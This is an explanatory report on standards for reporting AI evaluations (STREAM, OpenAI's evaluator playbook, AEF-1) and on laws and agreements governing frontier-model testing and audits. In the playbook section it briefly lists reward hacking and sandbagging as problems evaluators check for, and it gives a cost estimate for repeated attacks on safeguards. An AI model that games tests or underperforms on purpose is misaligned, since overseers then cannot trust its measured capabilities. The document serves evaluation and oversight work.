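STREAM, short for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist for developers' tests of chemical and biological risk. Its first version, from 2025, has 28 items in six groups:

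- what threat the test is relevant to, and which results would be worrying
- how the test was built and graded
- which model the developer tested, with what safeguards and elicitation
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some STREAM items are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so the summary counts 23 items. For most of the tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They let the companies challenge the results before finalising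 them.

At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria, fully or in part, for at least one test. Only eight were fully met anywhere. Individual tests did much worse:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
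| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The total differs because some criteria don't apply to every test. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a description of specific evidence that would have disproved the developer's conclusions.

One omission hid an improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's author, SecureBio, used the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but not how that might affect the result. (SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.)

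In its report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with people, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was possibly level with them on the other three. On the virology test, though, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

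These results describe the spring of 2025, before STREAM existed, and labs' reports may have changed a lot since then. McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, so the researchers were not neutral about which details matter. A high count would only mean that a developer had described its tests well. A report could meet every criterion and still describe a bad test, though readers would have enough detail to recognize it as bad.

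Some of STREAM's recommendations conflict with keeping tests secret. Reed and colleagues think one sample question, with dangerous details removed if necessary, is usually enough to show what a private test is like. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. Under this approach, a government could see the questions and the methods used to defeat safeguards, while the public would see only how the evaluators built and checked the test.

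### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI published its playbook for third-party evaluators in May 2026. It starts from the claim that the evaluator wants to support, because the right harness depends on the claim:

| Claim | Harness |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably be expected to use |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
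| Safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question |

OpenAI advises saying so whenever a comparison is between set-ups that were optimised differently. Following this advice would have prevented much of the confusion over Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

The playbook then lists five problems evaluators should look for: reward hacking, contamination, broken tasks, sandbagging and refusals. If a model refuses some questions in a capability test, evaluators should report how many.

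OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success when a model can try repeatedly. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is c / p. At $50 per attempt, even an attack that works in only 2% of attempts would cost an average of $2,500 per success, which many criminals could afford. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked.

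The most debatable advice concerns Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI wants outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once, because many customers will use them that way. It also suggests using Codex's open-source command-line version as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies.

The first request is reasonable, since a simpler harness can understate what a model can do. In a safety test, OpenAI gains nothing commercially from the higher score that Codex may produce. Evaluators may also use another harness, and they should, because an attacker won't necessarily choose Codex.

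Using Codex to rank OpenAI's models against competitors' is harder to defend. Its code is public, but the harness may still favor OpenAI's models because OpenAI can train them to work well with it, while Anthropic has more reason to train Claude for Claude Code. *SciWorkBench* didn't find that either harness was always better, so the bias may be small or vary with the task. The playbook's option of using a fixed set of harnesses is fairer. The set could include each company's own harness and a neutral one.

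In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to report the reasoning setting and the number of attempts. Four months later, it left both out of its launch table for Astra. If readers need these details to interpret an independent score, they need them at least as much for a score that the seller produced.

### AEF-1 and the evaluator's conduct

Even a carefully run and fully reported test is less convincing if the developer could influence what the evaluator wrote. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard addresses this risk. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, describes how it meets each part:

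| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Enough access and resources | Requests versions with and without safeguards, and reports when its access was insufficient |
| Few conflicts of interest | Accepts no payment that depends on results, gives developers no control over its research, and discloses any funding |
| Independent analysis | Chooses its own methods and controls the text of its public reports |
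| Transparent methods and results | Names the tests, harnesses, tools and settings, and says how long it had the model |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and trade secrets, but doesn't let developers remove bad results |

SecureBio also puts canary strings, which are unique pieces of text, into its tests so that it can search for leaked copies. It publishes corrections when it finds a mistake or changes its mind. It may refuse to run an evaluation if the developer doesn't protect dangerous material well enough.

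The first part of the standard depends on the developer. SecureBio can request a model without safeguards, but if the developer refuses, SecureBio can only say so in its report or turn down the work. The rule on money is also fairly lenient, because an evaluator may take a disclosed fee from the developer it tests. The open letter on embedded evaluators went further and ruled out other significant business with the developer.

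SecureBio also judges its own compliance, but its public statement makes it easier for a developer, a journalist or a former employee to point out a broken promise.

### What should accompany one score

According to FedScoop, the best models scored about 67% on DualChem, the test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge that Scale AI released this autumn. Suppose that a developer put this figure in a launch report for its model. STREAM is meant for exactly such a report, and the other texts cover how the developer or an outsider should have run the test. Together they would call for at least these details:

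| Detail | Source | Why it matters for the 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, reasoning effort, tools and budget | NIST, the Network, STREAM, OpenAI | Another setting might have produced a higher score |
| Safeguards in use and number of refusals | The Network, STREAM, OpenAI | If the model refused 10% of the questions and these scored zero, it got about 74% of the others right |
| Number of runs and a confidence interval | NIST, the Network, STREAM | With 600 independent questions and one run, the 95% interval is about 63% to 71% |
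| Who or what graded the answers, and how reliably | The Network, STREAM | A lenient grader would make the model look more dangerous |
| Human scores | STREAM | Chemistry graduates scored about 32% without help on dual-use tasks |
| The result that would have caused concern | STREAM | Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can call almost any score acceptable |
| Checks for leaked or broken questions | The Network, OpenAI | Private questions are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't look for errors in them |
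| Funding and other interests | AEF-1, Canada's institute | Scale wrote the test with government help and would like to build more |

The refusals and the threshold probably matter most, because they could change a reader's view of the risk even if the 67% is exactly right.

A launch table with 40 rows has no room for all these details. The lab could state many of them once for the whole table, such as the model version and the rule for choosing the effort setting, and link each score to a short record of the rest. The lab already needs most of this information to run the test.

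### Who enforces the standards

For the most part, nobody enforces these standards. NIST's draft is voluntary, and the Network's guide is advice, even though government bodies wrote it. OpenAI's competitors have no obligation to follow its playbook. An evaluator that breaks AEF-1 may lose its reputation if someone notices.

A NIST document can use "shall" without obliging anyone to follow it. In a July 2026 draft on AI documentation, NIST explains that the word only defines what counts as conforming. An organisation can ignore the document, but if it claims to conform, it must meet the requirements for the claim to be valid. This still helps customers, who can hold a company to a specific claim more easily than to a general promise of transparency.

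That draft may also become a formal standard. NIST plans to revise it after public comments and submit it to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Reaching consensus there could take a long time and weaken the requirements that labs dislike. NIST has also drafted another framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for judging the effects of AI systems in real use, and took comments on it until 6 October.

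In practice, organisations have the most power over how people run tests when they control something evaluators or labs want. OpenAI decides which outsiders can test its unreleased models, so they may be more likely to follow a request in its playbook than a recommendation from NIST. Large customers have similar power over the labs. The General Services Administration, which already gets help from NIST's testing centre, could refuse to consider any score reported without the number of runs, the harness and the budget. A lab that wanted a contract would then have to publish these details or supply them privately.

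## What laws and political agreements require

Unlike a standards body, a legislature can punish a developer that ignores its rules. The EU and three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers to test their models or disclose results, and Congress is considering another. Almost all of these duties concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A lab could face a large fine for lying about a dangerous capability, but exaggerating a coding score probably breaks no AI-specific law.

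| Instrument | Who it covers | Outside check | Enforcement | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk" | Usually, for companies that sign the Code of Practice | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Not required | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
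| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Not required | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; audits only above $500 million in annual revenue | Annual compliance audit | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, audits January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Yes, but with no common auditor or method | None | September 2026 |
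| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | US and participating state attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation per day | Mostly a year after enactment |

### The EU's AI Act

Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it tested the model and the results, and give that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Free open-source models are exempt from this unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the US laws.

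The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk, and the public gets at most a summary. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which could be enough to expose a badly faulty test or grader.

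Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search early and find nobody suitable. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means, so a company could claim to comply whether it gives evaluators an API account or opens its internal data to them.

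Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to challenge such claims. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and in serious cases have the model withdrawn from the market. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission had already obtained some access by agreement. On 1 June it confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026).

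### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are very similar apart from Illinois's audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Under SB 53, the report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and says how far outsiders took part. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test.

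SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could be fined for inventing a low score on a test of dangerous chemistry, but the ban wouldn't cover an invented score on a test of office work.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes it as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. If a developer's framework promised a hacking test before every release, the auditor could discover that the company had skipped one. But a company could fully comply with an undemanding framework, so a clean audit would be only limited evidence that its tests were good.

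### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI models. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". Applicants must state which benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use, and the agency must have procedures for suspending organisations for misconduct.

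Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A developer may still want to, because an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues the developer over harm caused by its AI.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bans unregistered people from selling the audits it covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version would have banned them from taking a job there for a year after the audit, which would have done more to stop auditors going easy on a future employer. The digest of the final law doesn't mention the one-year ban.

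Independent testers such as Epoch AI probably don't have to register. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines internal controls needed to comply with state law, and rerunning GPQA-Diamond on a model anyone can buy doesn't examine those controls.

Newsom also appointed a group of experts, who were due to report in November 2026. He asked them whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit and whether it should require evaluators inside the leading companies, an arrangement that so far depends on the companies' own pledges. The group's recommendations wouldn't bind developers without further action by the state.

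### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. The government didn't plan to publish the framework for these reviews, according to Forlini (2026), so outsiders can't tell what a reviewed model had to do.

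The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

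Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two signatories could therefore hire different auditors, give them different access and both keep their promise. However, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law.

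### The FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, which would go well beyond the state laws. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines two classes of developer by spending and revenue. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. This would include a start-up that spends heavily before it sells much, which the states' revenue threshold could miss. A very large developer has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion.

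Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Very large ones would also need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their framework and safeguards were adequate, which a compliance audit can leave out. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes first. The verifier would have a commercial reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unacceptably risky, unless it had warned the company and recommended an adequate fix.

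The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The largest developers' time limit for hiring a verifier would start only when the new federal office licensed one with room for a new client. If the office was slow to license verifiers, these developers would have compliance audits but no outside judgement of whether their safeguards were adequate.

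### Why quality scores fall outside

None of these laws, bills or agreements sets rules for how a lab runs or reports an ordinary quality benchmark. The FRONTIER Act comes close in places. Its sponsors say that developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, but the bill's list of required contents doesn't include general capabilities. The list covers items such as supported languages, intended uses and the results of catastrophic-risk assessments.

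The bill would ban knowingly inaccurate statements in that report about any of the listed subjects. It wouldn't cover a separate launch announcement, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's system card covers quality as well as safety. If Anthropic used it as its legal report, a false coding score might conceivably count as misleading readers about the model's intended use. That would give labs a reason to keep their advertising in a different document.

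Whether the disclosure rules apply to a score depends on how the lab uses it. If a lab relies on a coding test to conclude that its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, the result becomes part of a risk assessment and the rules apply.

A model's quality could also matter under the bill's definition of adequate safeguards, which requires the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would need some evidence of those benefits, and an inflated quality score could make a dangerous model look worth releasing.

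The EU AI Act's documentation duty comes closest to a rule on quality testing, because it covers a model's evaluation results in general. But the AI Office can keep those results confidential, so the duty doesn't help a buyer compare the benchmark scores that labs publish at launch. When the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems take effect, makers of products such as recruitment software will have to state in the instructions the accuracy of the finished product, rather than that of the model behind it.

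### Advertising and securities law

General consumer law can apply to misleading scores. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have evidence for objective claims before they advertise them. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

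Texas had already challenged a score for a generative model. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, had advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000, and the state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to explain what such metrics meant and how it calculated them. Many of the score tables that labs publish with new models include less explanation than this.

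No regulator, customer or competitor appears to have brought a case against a frontier lab over a benchmark score. xAI's Grok 3 chart could plausibly have prompted one, because it compared a score based on 64 attempts with a competitor's score based on one, and a comparison can mislead even if every number in it is correct. OpenAI's claim that Astra is "the best model for software engineering to date" may be harder to challenge than a specific percentage, because courts often treat vague boasts as mere sales talk.

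A customer would also have trouble proving a loss, since many buyers try a model before committing to it. Competitors have more money and a stronger motive to sue, and US law lets them do so over false advertising. But a lab that sued would probably have to reveal how it runs its own tests. In the EU, comparative advertising must compare features that others can verify, so a lab could have trouble using scores from an unpublished harness.

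In a precedent from computer hardware, buyers accused Intel of manipulating benchmarks to make its Pentium 4 processor look faster than a competitor's. Intel denied wrongdoing but settled in 2014, fourteen years after the processor went on sale, and offered eligible buyers $15 each. A case that slow would come too late to correct the score of an AI model that its developer replaces within months.

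Securities law protects investors in both public and private companies from false statements that matter to their decisions. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with Presto Automation, which had exaggerated how well its drive-through ordering system worked without human help. A false benchmark score could matter enough if a start-up used it as its main evidence when raising money, though a two-point error in a 40-row table rarely would. Investors would also generally have to show that the company knew the score was false or was reckless about it.

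### The dispute over mandatory audits

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries that evaluators will soften their findings to keep a company's business. Yet SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act let companies pay their own auditors. Both ban fees that depend on the result, but a company could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Licensing would limit how lenient the replacement could be.

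Bauer-Kahan also fears that companies will run tests just for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that legal requirements can have the opposite effect, because companies tend to do the minimum needed to comply. This is a good argument against a fixed list of tests, which labs would learn to pass. It is much weaker against mandatory access and publication, because even a company doing the minimum would have to let the auditor in and publish some of the results.

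Industry is divided. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says that large AI developers and safety advocates both support third-party auditing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also welcomed the June executive order, but this is weaker evidence of their views on audits because the order's review is voluntary.

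The White House prefers companies to check themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies can change a voluntary promise faster than Congress can amend a law, which helps when testing methods quickly go out of date. But they can also drop the promise when it becomes inconvenient.

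Some members of Congress want a single set of binding rules for the whole country. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that fifty different state laws could make the US fall behind China. The AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to overriding state laws when the sponsors published a draft in June, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. California State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said the state had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

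The three state laws are so similar that they haven't been much of a burden so far, except for Illinois's audit requirement. A developer could use the evidence from that audit for a federal one. The objection to overriding the state laws would be weaker if federal audits were already running when the state requirements ended.
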